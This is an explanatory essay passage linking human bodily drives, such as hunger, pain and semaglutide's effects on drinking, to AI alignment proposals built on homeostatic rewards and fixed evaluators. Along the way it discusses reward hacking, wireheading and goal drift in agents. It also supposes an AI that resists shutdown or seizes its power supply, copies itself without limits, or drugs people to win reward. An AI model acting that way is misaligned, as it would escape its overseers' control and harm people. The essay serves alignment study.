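In 2019 Kevin Hall and colleagues at the US National Institutes of Health reported an experiment with 20 adults who lived in a research hospital for four weeks. They received ultra-processed meals for two weeks and minimally processed meals for the other two. The meals offered were closely matched in calories, sugar, fat, fibre and salt, and people could eat as much as they liked. They ate about 500 kilocalories a day more on the ultra-processed diet and gained 0.9 kilograms, whereas they lost 0.9 kilograms on the minimally processed diet.

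Participants rated the two diets about equally pleasant, so temptation may not explain why they ate more of the processed food. They ate it faster, and may have swallowed more before signals from the gut could stop them. In that case, the overeating came less from an unusually strong attraction than from a stopping signal that evolved for food that takes longer to chew. Two weeks is too short to show whether people would have kept overeating.

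This is a milder failure than addiction. Hunger still led people to food and eating still ended it, but they ate more than their bodies needed. Many people who gain weight this way wish they ate less, so the arrangement often also fails when judged by what people want on reflection. Eating too much is probably less of a problem for reproduction than eating too little.

### When the signal is missing or misread

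Some people are born unable to feel pain. James Cox and colleagues (2006) described six of them, from three related families in northern Pakistan, who could feel touch, warmth, cold and pressure but had never felt pain. All six had injured their lips or tongues by biting themselves as small children, and two had lost the front third of the tongue. The cause was a fault in one gene, which normally helps pain-sensing nerve cells fire.

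The researchers had first heard about a boy who put knives through his arms and walked on burning coals as a street performer. He died around his fourteenth birthday after jumping off a roof. He presumably knew that knives cut, that coals burn and that people would watch. Without pain, knowing about the injuries gave him much less reason to stop. In Byrnes's theory, his brain would have lacked the signal that trains predictors to trigger a flinch from knives, so even a good world model would not have been tied to an inborn drive to avoid injury. The case is unusually clear evidence that knowing about an injury is separate from minding it, and that much of the minding depends on an inborn signal.

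Anorexia is harder to interpret. People with the illness eat far too little and may continue even when they are dangerously thin. A 2011 meta-analysis by Jon Arcelus and colleagues estimated that about 5 in 1,000 patients die each year, one in five of them by suicide. Researchers disagree about whether the hunger signal is weak, whether the brain misreads it, or whether patients feel it normally and override it out of fear of gaining weight. The standard of reflection is also hard to apply to anorexia. Some patients defend their diet when they are ill and regret it after they recover, and starvation can affect how people think, so it isn't clear which judgement should count.

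### When a commitment outweighs hunger

In 1981, republican prisoners at the Maze prison in Northern Ireland refused food to demand, among other things, the right to wear their own clothes. Ten died after 46 to 73 days without food. Relatives of several others authorised medical treatment after the men lost consciousness. Soon after the strike ended, the government let prisoners wear their own clothes.

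This was a complete failure by the standards of reproduction and of hunger itself. The strikers might have called it a success, since they pursued what they valued most, fully aware of the consequences. Van de Cruys and colleagues would say the strikers' commitment temporarily had more precision than their bodily expectations. The commitment may not have had to outweigh intense hunger the whole time, though, because hunger often fades after the first few days of a total fast.

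Even a hunger strike may depend on inborn drives. The prisoners were loyal to one another, and many people outside admired them. In Byrnes's theory, both loyalty and the wish for admiration come from inborn social rewards. If that is right, one set of drives overcame another through learned ideas about prisons, uniforms and nationhood. The genome can supply the drives without controlling which of them wins when learned ideas bring them into conflict.

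### What happens when a drug changes a bodily signal?

If bodily signals steer what people want, changing a signal should change their wants without teaching them anything new about the world. Appetite drugs come close to testing this. The gut releases the hormone GLP-1 after meals, and some brain cells make it too. Semaglutide, the drug in Wegovy, activates the hormone's receptors for much longer than GLP-1 itself does.

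In a 2017 study by John Blundell and colleagues, 30 people with obesity took semaglutide for 12 weeks and a placebo for another 12. On the drug, they ate 24 per cent fewer calories when they could eat freely. They also reported fewer cravings and showed a weaker preference for fatty foods, so the drug changed what they wanted to eat as well as how much. The injection itself taught them nothing new about fatty foods, though they may have learned something from feeling sick after eating them. This possibility also complicates the research on alcohol.

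Klausen, Justesen and colleagues (2026), in *Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, gave 108 people either semaglutide or a placebo for 26 weeks. All had obesity, wanted treatment for their drinking and had access to talking therapy. At the start, they drank heavily (at least 60 grams of alcohol a day for men and 48 for women) on about 17 days out of 30.

| Change after 26 weeks | Semaglutide | Placebo |
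|---|---|---|
| Share of days with heavy drinking | −41.1 percentage points | −26.4 percentage points |
| Craving, on a 30-point scale | −9.2 | −6.1 |
| Alcohol marker in the blood (µmol/L) | −0.24 | 0.00 |
| Body weight | −11.2 kg | −2.2 kg |

After adjustment for how much people drank at the start, the share of heavy drinking days fell 13.7 percentage points more with semaglutide than with placebo, or about four days a month. People reported their own drinking, so the blood marker is an important check. It fell in the semaglutide group, which is good evidence that the drug reduced drinking. It didn't fall in the placebo group, so people there may have cut back less than they said.

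Other results are more mixed. *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder* reports that an earlier trial of a similar drug, exenatide, in 127 people found no overall effect on heavy drinking, although drinking fell among the 30 with obesity. AJMC's *Can Oral Semaglutide Reduce Heavy Drinking in Alcohol Use Disorder?* (2026) describes a trial of semaglutide pills in 50 people. The pills didn't reduce craving in response to alcohol cues in the laboratory, one of the effects the trial was designed to test, but people had fewer days of heavy drinking. Gray (2026), in *Adults started GLP-1 drugs—then noticed an unexpected change in one habit*, describes a survey that included 368 people who had taken these drugs. Nearly half of those who drank said they had cut back within three months, but we can't tell from the survey how many would have done so anyway.

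*When weight-loss drugs reduce drinking* examines whether the benefit comes from a change in the brain's reward system, from weight loss or from aversion. Alcohol is high in calories, so a person whose brain registers plenty of energy might want less of it, just as they would want less of a high-calorie food such as cheese. In the trial by Klausen and colleagues, people on semaglutide who lost more weight also tended to cut their heavy drinking more, which fits this explanation. But both changes could have been larger in people who responded more strongly to the drug.

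A learned aversion is also a plausible explanation. In the same trial, 57 per cent of people on semaglutide reported nausea and 24 per cent reported an aversion to food, compared with 7 and 2 per cent on the placebo. If people felt sick after drinking, they could have learned to dislike alcohol, as mice learn to avoid grape Kool-Aid. Klausen and colleagues think nausea is unlikely to explain the result because it was mostly temporary, but a taste aversion can outlast the illness that caused it. Some people may also have guessed from their nausea which injection they were getting. Following people after they stop the drug could help separate the explanations. Drinking should return quickly if the reduction depended on the current signal, and more slowly if people had learned an aversion.

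Smoking is a useful comparison because cigarettes contain no calories. In *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, a 2025 trial of a low dose in 48 people, smokers on the drug cut down on cigarettes more than smokers on the placebo. Klausen and colleagues found no clear effect, but only 31 of their participants smoked. *GLP-1 Analogues in the Neurobiology of Addiction* reports that in animals, these drugs weaken the preference for places where the animals received nicotine, cocaine or amphetamine. This suggests the drugs don't act only on the need for energy.

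The trials therefore support the idea that a bodily signal can change what people want, but the effect may be less specific than the mouse experiments suggested, where hunger strengthened the response to a food cue but not to a water cue. A signal that normally indicates enough food also seems to reduce interest in alcohol, and there was no selection pressure to prevent this.

### Why don't more people stimulate their own reward circuits?

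People who take semaglutide to lose weight alter a bodily signal to weaken a drive they don't want. But few people try wireheading, AI researchers' term for triggering one's own reward circuits when nothing good has happened. The name comes from experiments in which rats pressed a lever to send current into their own brains, sometimes until they collapsed. Wireheading is the closest human counterpart to reward hacking in AI.

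Turner (2022), in *Reward is not the optimization target*, argues that people avoid wireheading because reward strengthens the thoughts that led to it. Someone who goes out for pizza is mostly thinking about the pizza, their friends and the way to the restaurant, so the reward makes them more likely to pursue those things again. They come to value reward itself only to the extent that they were thinking about it. By the time they learn that a brain electrode could be more rewarding than any pizza, they already care about other things, such as their dog, and can foresee that the electrode would make them stop caring. Turner accepts that people value reward to some degree, and expects most would rather have the pleasure of pizza without the pizza than the pizza without the pleasure.

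People may also abstain because they have never had the opportunity. *AGI and Wireheading* argues that wireheading has only a weak pull on people who haven't tried it, because they know only in theory how good it would feel, and concern for their families can easily outweigh that. After one experience, the brain remembers the reward and keeps bringing the idea to mind. Turner's essay allows for this in a footnote, which recommends keeping cocaine away from children until they can understand what addiction would do to them.

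Sudden changes in access to heroin provide a rough test of how much access affects addiction. American soldiers in Vietnam could easily get cheap, very pure heroin. The sociologist Lee Robins found that nearly half of them tried heroin or opium there and about a fifth became addicted. After they went home, only 5 per cent of the addicted men relapsed within ten months and 12 per cent within three years. Access clearly matters, although the soldiers also left behind the war's danger and boredom and the places they associated with the drug.

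Limited access can't be the whole explanation, since most people who try heroin don't become addicted, and most people who drink don't become alcoholics even though alcohol is sold almost everywhere. But an electrode may be harder to resist than either drug. In 1986 Russell Portenoy and colleagues described a woman whose doctors had implanted an electrode to relieve chronic pain, which also gave her erotic sensations. At her worst she stimulated herself all day, neglected her family and hygiene, and developed a sore on the finger she used to turn the dial. At times she begged others to limit her access to the device, then demanded it back.

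One patient with severe pain can't show what most people would do. Still, she could foresee the harm and wanted to avoid it. In Turner's account that should protect people, but it wasn't enough once she had the device. She tried instead to restrict her own access, as parents do for their children and governments do with laws against heroin. The two explanations therefore partly overlap, because learned values may protect people best before their first exposure, by leading them to keep the button out of reach. *Wireheading as a Possible Contributor to Civilizational Decline* warns that technology could make this harder, for instance if people could grow plants with an added gene for morphine at home.

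## What happens when artificial agents are given internal needs?

Programmers can remove a need from an artificial agent and leave everything else unchanged, which nobody can do with a rat's need for salt. Simulations can therefore show more clearly what a need adds to a learner. So far researchers have mostly tried this with small simulated agents. For larger systems there are proposals but few experiments.

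The psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built an early machine of this kind, the homeostat, at an English hospital in 1948. He connected four control units from Royal Air Force bombers, each with a magnet on top, and the machine had to keep the magnets near their central positions. According to the introduction to a reprint of Ashby's *Principles of the self-organizing system*, if a disturbance pushed one of a few essential variables out of its safe range, a higher level of the machine kept randomly resetting the connections at the lower level until it found ones that brought the variables back.

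Ashby fixed the range and let his machine, the homeostat, find its own way to stay within it. Kulveit divides the work between the genome and the brain in roughly the same way. But the homeostat had no world model, so it couldn't predict disturbances, and it found solutions only by chance.

### Agents that learn to stay in range

Recent agents learn from experience instead, usually with the drive-reduction reward of Keramati and Gutkin. Their simulated animal learned to warm up before an expected fall in temperature. In a version that Yoshida and colleagues describe, a bell sounds before the cold, and the agent learns to shiver at the bell just enough to offset the cold, and not to shiver without it. The only comparison is with the same agent before training, so the simulation shows that this reward can produce anticipation, but not that it works better than other rewards.

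Other simulated agents learned to move their whole bodies because they needed food, although nothing rewarded movement itself. Yoshida and colleagues also point out that an agent with linked needs may let one get worse for a while to repair another. A fever, for example, raises an animal's temperature above normal but helps to fight the infection, so the total error over time is smaller.

### When one agent's need affects another

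Yoshida and Man (2025), in *Homeostatic Coupling for Prosocial Behavior*, tested whether agents with needs would help each other. They based their simplest simulation on experiments in which capuchin monkeys shared food through a mesh. Each of two agents has either high or low energy. At each step, high energy has a 10 per cent chance of becoming low, and low energy stays low until the agent gets food. Only one agent has food, and at each step it can eat some or pass some to its partner, which can only wait. The trial ends if either agent's energy stays low for ten steps.

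An agent's drive is about 0.05 when its energy is high and 3.00 when its energy is low. Yoshida and Man compared four versions of the agent that had food. One had no information about its partner, one could observe the partner's energy, one had half of the partner's drive added to its own, and one had both the information and the added drive.

A short calculation shows why adding the partner's drive to the agent's own matters. Suppose the agent with food is high and its partner is low. If the agent eats, it stays high and its partner stays low. If it passes the food, it runs a 10 per cent risk of becoming low, which raises its own drive by about 0.29 on average. Without the added drive, it gets nothing in return. If half of the partner's drive is added, feeding the partner reduces the agent's total drive by about 1.47, which clearly outweighs the risk. Looking only one step ahead, the agent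 should feed a low partner whenever the weight on the partner's drive is above 0.1. If both are low, it should feed itself first.

Without the added drive, the trained agents rarely shared food, even when they could see that their partner was hungry, much like the boy in Pakistan who knew that knives cut but felt no pain. With the drive, both agents lasted much longer. Agents that had the drive but couldn't see their partner's energy passed food very often, apparently as a precaution, while those that could see it passed food more selectively.

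In a harder version, the agent had to collect food at one end of a row of five positions and carry it to a partner stuck at the other end. Energy was now a continuous number with a set point of 0. It fell by 0.003 at each step and rose by 0.1 with each meal, and the trial ended if either agent's energy went below −1 or above 1.

Yoshida and Man also ran trials in which the agent could not see its partner's energy directly. Instead, a fixed function turned each agent's energy into five numbers that others could see, a crude facial expression. Since the agent knew its own energy and expression, it could train a decoder to infer energy from expression, then apply the decoder to its partner. The table gives the average number of steps for which both agents survived.

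| How the agent used its estimate of the partner's energy | Trained decoder | Untrained decoder |
|---|---|---|
| As information only | 342 | 295 |
| As an addition to its own drive | 2,147 | 1,628 |
| Both | 2,812 | 1,182 |

A partner that starts at its set point and never eats lasts about 333 steps, so the agents in the top row gave almost no help. Agents that used the estimate in both ways kept the pair alive about eight times as long. The advantage of also having the information is less certain, because results varied widely between runs. Yoshida and Man didn't expect an untrained decoder to help at all and can't fully explain why it did.

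The decoder resembles Byrnes's account of how Maria's brain interprets Tom's misery with patterns it learned from her own feelings. But the decoder worked because both agents expressed their energy in exactly the same way. An AI and a person wouldn't express theirs the same way, so an AI couldn't learn to recognise human hunger just by studying its own battery.

The help goes beyond self-interest in one sense, because the helper gains no energy from it and, in these two simulations, the partner can never help in return. The partner's collapse also ends the trial for the helper, but the reward counts only changes in drive, so an early end carries no penalty in itself. In a third simulation, both agents could move, and an accident could leave either one helpless until the other fed it. A helper might receive help in return there, but agents without the added drive still didn't learn to help.

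However, the helper is still reducing its own drive, which includes the partner's need only because Yoshida and Man put it there. The agents learned how to help, but they did not learn to care whether their partner was hungry. Feeding the partner was also their only way to reduce the shared drive, whereas Maria can relieve her discomfort by looking away.

### What would count as interoception in a machine?

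Many machines monitor themselves without having anything like a drive. A phone measures its battery level, but usually just displays the number. Candia-Rivera (2026), in *Interoceptive machine framework*, reserves the word "interoceptive" for systems in which such measurements control behaviour, and sets four requirements:

1. The agent keeps accurate estimates of its own condition, such as its energy, internal load or uncertainty.
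2. It keeps these variables within limits when something outside disturbs them.
3. It tracks how uncertain it is and adjusts its behaviour to match, for example by learning faster or exploring more.
4. It changes its subgoals when its internal state drifts, instead of relying only on a reward that someone else defined.

Yoshida and Man's agents seem to meet the first two requirements and perhaps the fourth, but they don't track their own uncertainty, so homeostatic reward alone isn't enough to meet them all. The requirements concern only how a system works, and Candia-Rivera doesn't claim that a machine that met them would feel anything.

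Internal state can also change how an agent chooses. Candia-Rivera uses a standard formula in which the probability of an action a depends on its expected value Q and a "temperature" τ, which here varies with the internal state v:

probability of a ∝ exp( Q(a) ÷ τ(v) )

Suppose two actions have values of 2 and 1. At a temperature of 1, the agent takes the better one 73 per cent of the time. At 0.25 it does so 98 per cent of the time, and at 4 only 56 per cent. A robot with a low battery could lower this temperature and favour the actions it already values most, or raise it and search more widely for a charger. Candia-Rivera cites biological support for both responses. The framework is therefore flexible, but a designer has to decide which response suits each need.

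### Can success at a task make up for damage?

Candia-Rivera's framework gives each internal variable a preferred range and penalises the agent for leaving it:

penalty = Σ ρᵢ Φ(vᵢ)

reward = task reward − λ × penalty

Here vᵢ is an internal variable, Φ measures how far it is outside its range, and ρᵢ is its importance. The number λ sets how much the penalty counts relative to the task. Candia-Rivera suggests that the penalty may keep success at a task from making up for severe internal instability, just as survival needs do in animals.

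But a simple subtraction doesn't prevent it. Suppose a robot's motor is safe up to 80 degrees, the penalty is the square of any excess, and λ is 1:

| Choice | Task reward | Motor temperature | Penalty | Total reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Work slowly | 10 | 80 | 0 | 10 |
| Work fast | 50 | 85 | 25 | 25 |

The robot works fast and overheats. Raising λ to 4 changes the total for fast work to −50, so the robot slows down. But a task reward of 150 for fast work raises the total to 50, and the robot overheats again. For any fixed λ and any finite penalty, a large enough task reward will outweigh the damage. Capping the task reward at each step helps only partly, because an agent may accept one step of damage for many later steps of reward. Animals don't have an absolute safeguard either, as the hunger strikers showed.

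A designer could instead rule out every action that takes the agent out of range, whatever the task reward. But almost any action carries some small risk, so an agent that always puts safety first may never get round to the task. In *Why modelling multi-objective homeostasis is essential for AI alignment*, Roland Pihlakas (2025) imagines an AI that uses all the resources it can get to verify that it is completely safe. Pihlakas therefore thinks safety measures need diminishing returns too.

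Another approach is to tie an agent's abilities to its condition, and *The Conditions of Physical Embodiment Enable Generalization and Care* (2025) lists ways to do this. As the agent's energy runs down, its sensors could become less precise, its movements weaker and its computing time shorter. The agent would then have a practical reason to look after itself, since damage would make it worse at everything else. But a big enough immediate reward could still outweigh that reason. The proposal would also have the agent preserve and expand its future options, which could give it a reason to resist being switched off.

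### Can language models keep several needs in balance?

A language model can be told to keep numbers within a range, even though it has no battery to maintain. Pihlakas and Kuriakose (2025) tested this in *BioBlue* with two small models released in 2024, Claude 3.5 Haiku and GPT-4o mini. They ran each task ten times, with 100 steps per run. At each step, the model received the current values and its latest reward as text, then chose how much to consume.

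Both models did well with a single variable. With two, each had a target of 100 and drifted at random, and the model could add to either one or wait for it to fall. Both models often started well and then pushed one variable far above its target. This is one of GPT-4o mini's worst runs:

| Step | Added to A | Added to B | A's distance from target | B's distance from target |
|---|---|---|---|---|
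| 7 | 0 | 0 | +4 | +3 |
| 10 | 0 | 10 | −2 | +24 |
| 35 | 0 | 35 | +6 | +418 |
| 99 | 0 | 325 | −6 | +10,984 |

The reward correctly penalised both too much and too little, so the model received lower rewards as its performance got worse. It still kept A close to its target throughout.

In another task, the models could collect two goods without limit, but each good was worth less the more of it they had, so a balanced mixture was best. In one run, Claude 3.5 Haiku spent its whole allowance on the first good from step 11 and finished with 1,076 of it and 154 of the other. Pihlakas, Kuriakose and Datta Gupta, in *Systematic runaway-optimiser-like LLM failure modes*, report that an explicit hint to keep the goods balanced improved performance considerably, but some runs still failed. In one run with the hint, GPT-4o mini still put everything into the second good from step 6.

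Pihlakas and Kuriakose suggest several explanations. The models may fall back on maximising something when uncertain, perhaps because developers combine training rewards by simple addition. They may also copy the pattern of their own recent answers. The run in the table fits the copying explanation better. For long stretches the model added 15, 20, 25, 30 and so on to B, as if continuing a sequence of numbers. An agent maximising its reward would have stopped. The outcome resembles that of a runaway optimiser, but the cause may be quite different. Pihlakas and Kuriakose say their results concern behaviour rather than mechanisms.

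It is hard to tell how common these failures are. The published examples are selected, and Pihlakas and colleagues prefer not to average the runs because failures begin at different steps and can affect either variable. That is a good reason not to average the curves, but they could still have counted the failed runs. They published the logs, so someone else could count them.

Newer models may keep to their goals more steadily. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) describes agents whose goal was to maximise a fictional hedge fund's profits in a stock-trading simulation. Recent models kept to the goal under pressure to abandon it, but when their context contained the record of a weaker agent that had drifted, they often drifted too and didn't correct themselves. This also suggests that models copy what is in their context, though these agents had only one goal and no needs to balance.

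The *BioBlue* experiments show only that telling two language models to keep variables in range didn't reliably work, though a few lines of ordinary code could have done it by adding whatever was missing from each variable. They don't test whether homeostatic reward would produce balanced language models, because the models learned about their targets from a prompt, and nobody had trained them on the task or made their functioning depend on it.

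### Would bounded goals prevent extreme behaviour?

AI safety researchers often worry about agents that maximise something without limit, such as an AI that turns everything it can reach into paperclips. Pihlakas argues that homeostatic goals are safer because they specify how much is enough. The suggested reward is:

reward = −Σ wᵢ (targetᵢ − actualᵢ)²

Each wᵢ is the weight on one goal. An agent whose target is 100 paperclips loses reward if it makes 200, and it can stop once it has 100. Squaring the errors also prevents a surplus in one goal from making up for a shortfall in another. If an agent needs 10 units each of food and water, having 20 of food and none of water scores −200, whereas a simple sum of the amounts would treat this as equal to 10 of each.

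Pihlakas also expects a homeostatic agent to accept new targets more readily, since it can be designed on the assumption that its targets will change. This willingness would have to be designed separately from the target itself, because an agent that judges the future by its present target of 100 paperclips has a reason to stop people from changing the target to zero. Pihlakas acknowledges that the details still need working out and testing.

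A more basic problem is that the number of paperclips has a limit, but the agent can always become more confident in that number. If a thief emptied the bin, the penalty would be 100², or 10,000, so a 1 per cent chance of theft gives an expected penalty of 100. A lock that cuts the chance to 1 in 10,000 reduces the expected penalty to 1, and a fortress that cuts it to 1 in a million reduces it to 0.01. Each improvement reduces the expected penalty by less than the one before, but an agent with no other goals always has something to gain from more protection.

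Other goals can make the agent stop, because the fortress isn't worth building if it would use energy or land that the agent values at more than 0.99. A respondent to Pihlakas's essay thought that an agent could get round this by delegating. In their example, an AI's goal is to have exactly 100 paperclips in a bin, but it is too "lazy" to protect them properly. It rents a server, copies its own program there and removes the laziness from the copy, which then keeps working to make the paperclips more secure. An AI with several goals could do the same, and pursue its other goals while the copy built the fortress.

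Pihlakas agreed that this could happen, but replied that making the copy wouldn't be free, that the copy should also have balanced goals, and that the original agent would be responsible for what the copy did. Responsibility deters an agent only if it cares about the consequences, and requiring the copy to be balanced assumes that the first agent wants it to be. Pihlakas's stronger point is that an agent with several goals would consider how the fortress affected its other goals before launching the copy. How much this protects people depends on whether those goals include the things they would mind losing. If no goal covers farmland, for example, nothing in the agent's reward will stop the copy from building on it.

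Yoshida and Man's simulations contain a mild example of excess under uncertainty. Agents that shared their partner's drive but couldn't observe its energy fed the partner indiscriminately, although too much food was also an error in the version with continuous energy. People also have limited appetites, but they have cleared forests and built granaries to make sure they can eat next year.

An unreachable target causes a different problem. Because the errors are squared, the need furthest from its target gets the most attention, and one that can never be satisfied could take up all the agent's effort. Pihlakas says such an agent would need a way to give up on a goal. Another respondent suggested training models on about five quite different tasks at once, so that they learn to leave one when it is good enough and move on to the next. This might teach a model to divide its effort sensibly,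 but it wouldn't by itself remove the incentive to make each result more certain.

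## What could serve as a fixed reference signal for a large AI model?

The agents in these simulations had an energy level that rose when they ate and fell when they didn't, regardless of what they had learned. A large language model has no such variable, so its developers need another reference signal, a fixed standard for judging the model's states or outputs. The model's learning must not change what that signal means.

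Byrnes's account of the brain has four parts, and each has a rough counterpart in the training of a language model:

| Part | In the brain | In a language model |
|---|---|---|
| Learned model | The cortex | The network, which first learns to predict text |
| Fixed evaluator | The hypothalamus and brainstem | The program or model that gives the reward |
| Predictors between them | Cells that forecast food, pain and so on | A critic, which forecasts the reward |
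| Ground truth that corrects the predictors | Sugar on the tongue, an injury, a full stomach | Checked answers in maths and programming, otherwise mostly people's opinions |

The first three matches are fairly good. Byrnes points out in *New version of "Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety"* that an AI that learns as brains do would have a slot in its source code for the reward function, and its programmers could put whatever they liked there. Predictors also exist. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) fitted a simple linear formula that uses a model's internal activity on a problem to predict the average reward its answers will earn. The formula was about as accurate as a separate critic network, and often more accurate.

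The match between brains and language models is much worse for the ground truth. If a rat expects sugar, its tongue soon registers whether any has arrived. Language models have something similar in maths and programming, because a program can check the answer or run the code. But if someone asks a model whether to leave their job, nothing in the model will register whether the advice helped, so developers usually have to rely on somebody's opinion of the answer.

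The signals also differ in when they operate. A rat's hypothalamus responds to hunger throughout its life, but a language model usually receives reward only during training. According to Asterisk, what such a model has learned is fixed once training ends. If the model acquired a concern for people, that concern would then have to last without a signal to correct it.

### LeCun's unchangeable cost module

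Yann LeCun's 2022 design for human-level AI centres on a fixed evaluator. This "intrinsic cost" module produces a single number for the agent's current discomfort, and the agent plans its actions to keep that number low over the long run. The agent learns its world model and a critic that forecasts the cost, but LeCun writes that the cost module itself must be "immutable and not subject to learning" to keep the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour.

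The cost depends partly on the machine's own state, such as a low battery or dangerous heat, and partly on people. LeCun suggests that it could fall when a robot perceives joy in people nearby and rise when it perceives their pain. The terms for people are harder to build, because a voltmeter can read a battery without learning anything, but a robot has to learn what joy looks like. The unchangeable module would therefore have to respond to a learned code that nobody can specify in advance, which is the problem Turner described with the AI that was supposed to value trees.

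Byrnes criticised both kinds of term in 2023, in *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. Even a simple term can be dangerous in a capable AI. If a low battery counts as bad, the AI has a reason to make sure nobody can refuse to recharge it, by sweet-talking people or taking control of its power supply. Pain and curiosity would give it similar reasons. Treating the AI well might not help, because sociopaths also feel hunger, pain and curiosity, and they don't reliably respond to kindness with kindness.

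LeCun's paper contains only a few phrases about the cost module's terms for people, so Byrnes had to guess how they might work. In Byrnes's version, people watch video from the robot's cameras and score each frame from 1 to 10 on five questions, such as whether someone nearby is joyful, in pain or praising the robot. A network learns to predict a weighted average of the scores. The engineers then freeze the network and install it in the cost module.

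Byrnes imagines an AI that straps people to beds and gives them heroin until they deliriously thank it. The frozen network might well score this scene very highly, since the raters never saw anything like it. The critic also has to score plans unlike any the AI has tried. In both cases, an AI that searches widely for high scores will tend to find scores that are wrong.

Byrnes accepts that the AI might not want this, since most people know about heroin and don't seek it out, but he objects that nobody has given a strong reason to expect anything better. A reply, *H-JEPA might be technically alignable in a modified form*, suggests changes to the design. It adds that looking for flaws in the design is useful even if nobody builds it, because researchers will need practice at finding flaws in alignment proposals written by AI.

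Engineers have since built parts of the design. In June 2025 Meta, where LeCun then worked, published V-JEPA 2, a world model that learned from more than a million hours of video and could plan a robot arm's movements. It planned by minimising the difference between the scene it predicted and a picture of the goal, which a person had to supply. V-JEPA 2 is evidence that the learned part of the design can work, but it had no inborn drives, so it didn't test the cost module.

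### Hinton's maternal instincts

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for work on neural networks, argued at a conference in August 2025 that developers should give AI a drive something like "maternal instincts", because a baby has a great deal of control over its far more capable mother. He didn't specify a mechanism. *An Approach to Hinton's Mother-Child Proposal* (Balogh, 2026) reports that when someone asked him that November whether work on the idea had begun, he answered "Not really".

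Hinton still thinks the protective drive is missing. In September 2026, Ma quoted him in *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* as saying that current systems' main concern is achieving whatever goal people give them, not our well-being. A month later, he questioned whether a protective drive could last in systems that can change their own code, according to EconoTimes in *2024 Nobel Laureate Geoffrey Hinton Says Future AI Must Protect People* (2026).

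Balogh has now specified a version of the proposal in mathematical detail, though only for a tiny simulated world. The AI starts as the child, and a "mother" network teaches it to care about other people before leaving it on its own. At each step there is a 50% chance that someone asks for water, and the AI has two steps to bring it. The water may be clean or poisoned. The AI can hand it over, swap it for clean water, work on its own task for a reward, or do a faster version of that task for a larger reward.

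The fixed part is a list of harms. Poisoning someone has a grade of 0, failing to bring water in time has a grade of 0.2, and an outcome without harm has a grade of 1. The grades depend on what happens to the person, not on what anyone reports. The AI then learns a measure of how acceptable each action is:

g(s, a) = 1 − C(s, a)

Here s is the situation and a is the action. C is the smallest level of harm that the AI can guarantee not to exceed if it takes this action now and chooses well afterwards. When the water is poisoned and two steps remain, the values are:

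| Action | Immediate grade | g |
|---|---|---|
| Hand over the water | 0 | 0 |
| Do the fast task | 0.2 | 0.2 |
| Do the ordinary task | 1 | 0.2 |
| Swap the water | 1 | 1 |

The ordinary task harms nobody straight away. But it leaves only one step, which isn't enough to swap the water and then deliver it.

The AI may take only actions for which g is at least 0.5, or those with the highest g if none reaches 0.5. From these, it takes the action it values most. No task reward can outweigh this veto, though a large enough one could outweigh Candia-Rivera's penalty. Balogh shows that multiplying rewards by g would fail in the same way as the penalty. If the AI compares only immediate values, and g is 0.2 for its own task and 1 for swapping the water, it would choose the task whenever the task was worth more than five times as much as the swap.

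In a second simulated world, the AI prepared a reply before saying it to someone. By design, further training made its internal representations of a harmless and a harmful reply more alike. A protective rule allowed a change to the network only if a simple readout could still separate permitted from forbidden actions by a set margin. The protected networks finished all 270 speech episodes without a harmful word and caused no avoidable harm in 486 episodes.

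These guarantees require a correct model of what each action leads to and a description that sorts every situation and action into one of 27 roles. The roles are inadequate if two requests arrive at the same time. A language model would have to infer the roles from whatever words people used, and Balogh leaves open whether large models form such a description. The calculation of C also assumes the worst outcome at every step. That is reasonable when an action has only a few possible outcomes, but in ordinary life almost any action could conceivably end in disaster, so the veto might rarely allow anything but the most cautious option.

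Balogh's results also don't settle Hinton's doubt about systems that change their own code. They assume the AI can't tamper with the veto or the rule for accepting changes, and Balogh has no general result on whether an AI would choose to keep them.

*Care, Human Enfeeblement, and the Existential Implications of AGI* (2026) raises a more basic objection to such fixed lists, arguing that human values don't exist before care as fixed objects that someone could elicit and encode. The objection is more persuasive for ideals such as a meaningful life than for harms such as poisoning, which people would be unlikely to take off a list.

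### Frozen reward models and drift penalties

Developers of language models already use fixed signals, though much less ambitious ones. To make a reward model, they show people pairs of answers, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the choice. They then freeze this network and use its scores as the reward. The scores reflect what the raters preferred among the answers they saw, and the signal stays fixed only until the developers train a new reward model on new ratings.

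Frozen judges can also be cheap. *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a detector, fitted to the internal activity of a small frozen language model, that estimates the probability that an answer meets a given criterion. These probabilities are combined into a reward. The detector needed only 3,766 labels, which cost about $2.43.

Developers often add a penalty for drifting away from an earlier version of the model. The model is then trained to maximise:

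J = E[ r(y) ] − β KL[ π(y) ‖ π₀(y) ]

- y is an answer and r(y) is its score from the reward model. E is the average over the answers that the model gives.
- π(y) is the probability that the model now gives this answer, and π₀(y) is the probability under the frozen earlier model.
- KL is the same measure of difference between distributions as in active inference, and β sets how much drift costs.

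If training works perfectly, the result is:

π*(y) ∝ π₀(y) e^(r(y)/β)

Suppose the earlier model gives a vague answer 90 per cent of the time and a clear one 10 per cent of the time, and the reward model scores them 0 and 2. With β at 1, the trained model gives the clear answer 45 per cent of the time. With β at 4 this falls to about 15 per cent, and with β at 0.5 it rises to 86 per cent. An answer that the earlier model would never give still has a probability of zero after training, however high its score.

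The penalty limits how far a model can exploit the reward model's mistakes, but its only reference is the earlier model's habits. If the earlier model flattered people, the penalty helps preserve the flattery.

The algebra closely resembles that of active inference. Maximising J is equivalent to minimising KL[ π ‖ π* ], so training pulls the model towards a fixed distribution, much as the risk term pulls an animal's plans towards its prior preference. But the animal's preference is about what it will observe, such as whether it is fed, whereas π* covers only the text the model produces. A model could therefore match π* exactly and still give advice that leaves everyone who follows it worse off.

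### Rewards from a model's internal activity

A probe is a small detector that reads a concept from a model's internal activity. The simplest kind multiplies each number in that activity by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Engineers fit the weights to labelled examples, then freeze them.

*Features as Rewards* (2026) used this kind of signal to reduce hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. Researchers used the base model's activity to estimate how likely a statement was to be correct, and rewarded a second copy of the model for text that scored well. This reduced hallucinations by 58 per cent, at about a hundredth of the cost of having a large language model judge the text. The method depends on the base model's activity being a good guide to the truth. The researchers found that the activity was a good guide for hallucinations,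 but this would need to be checked separately for other concepts.

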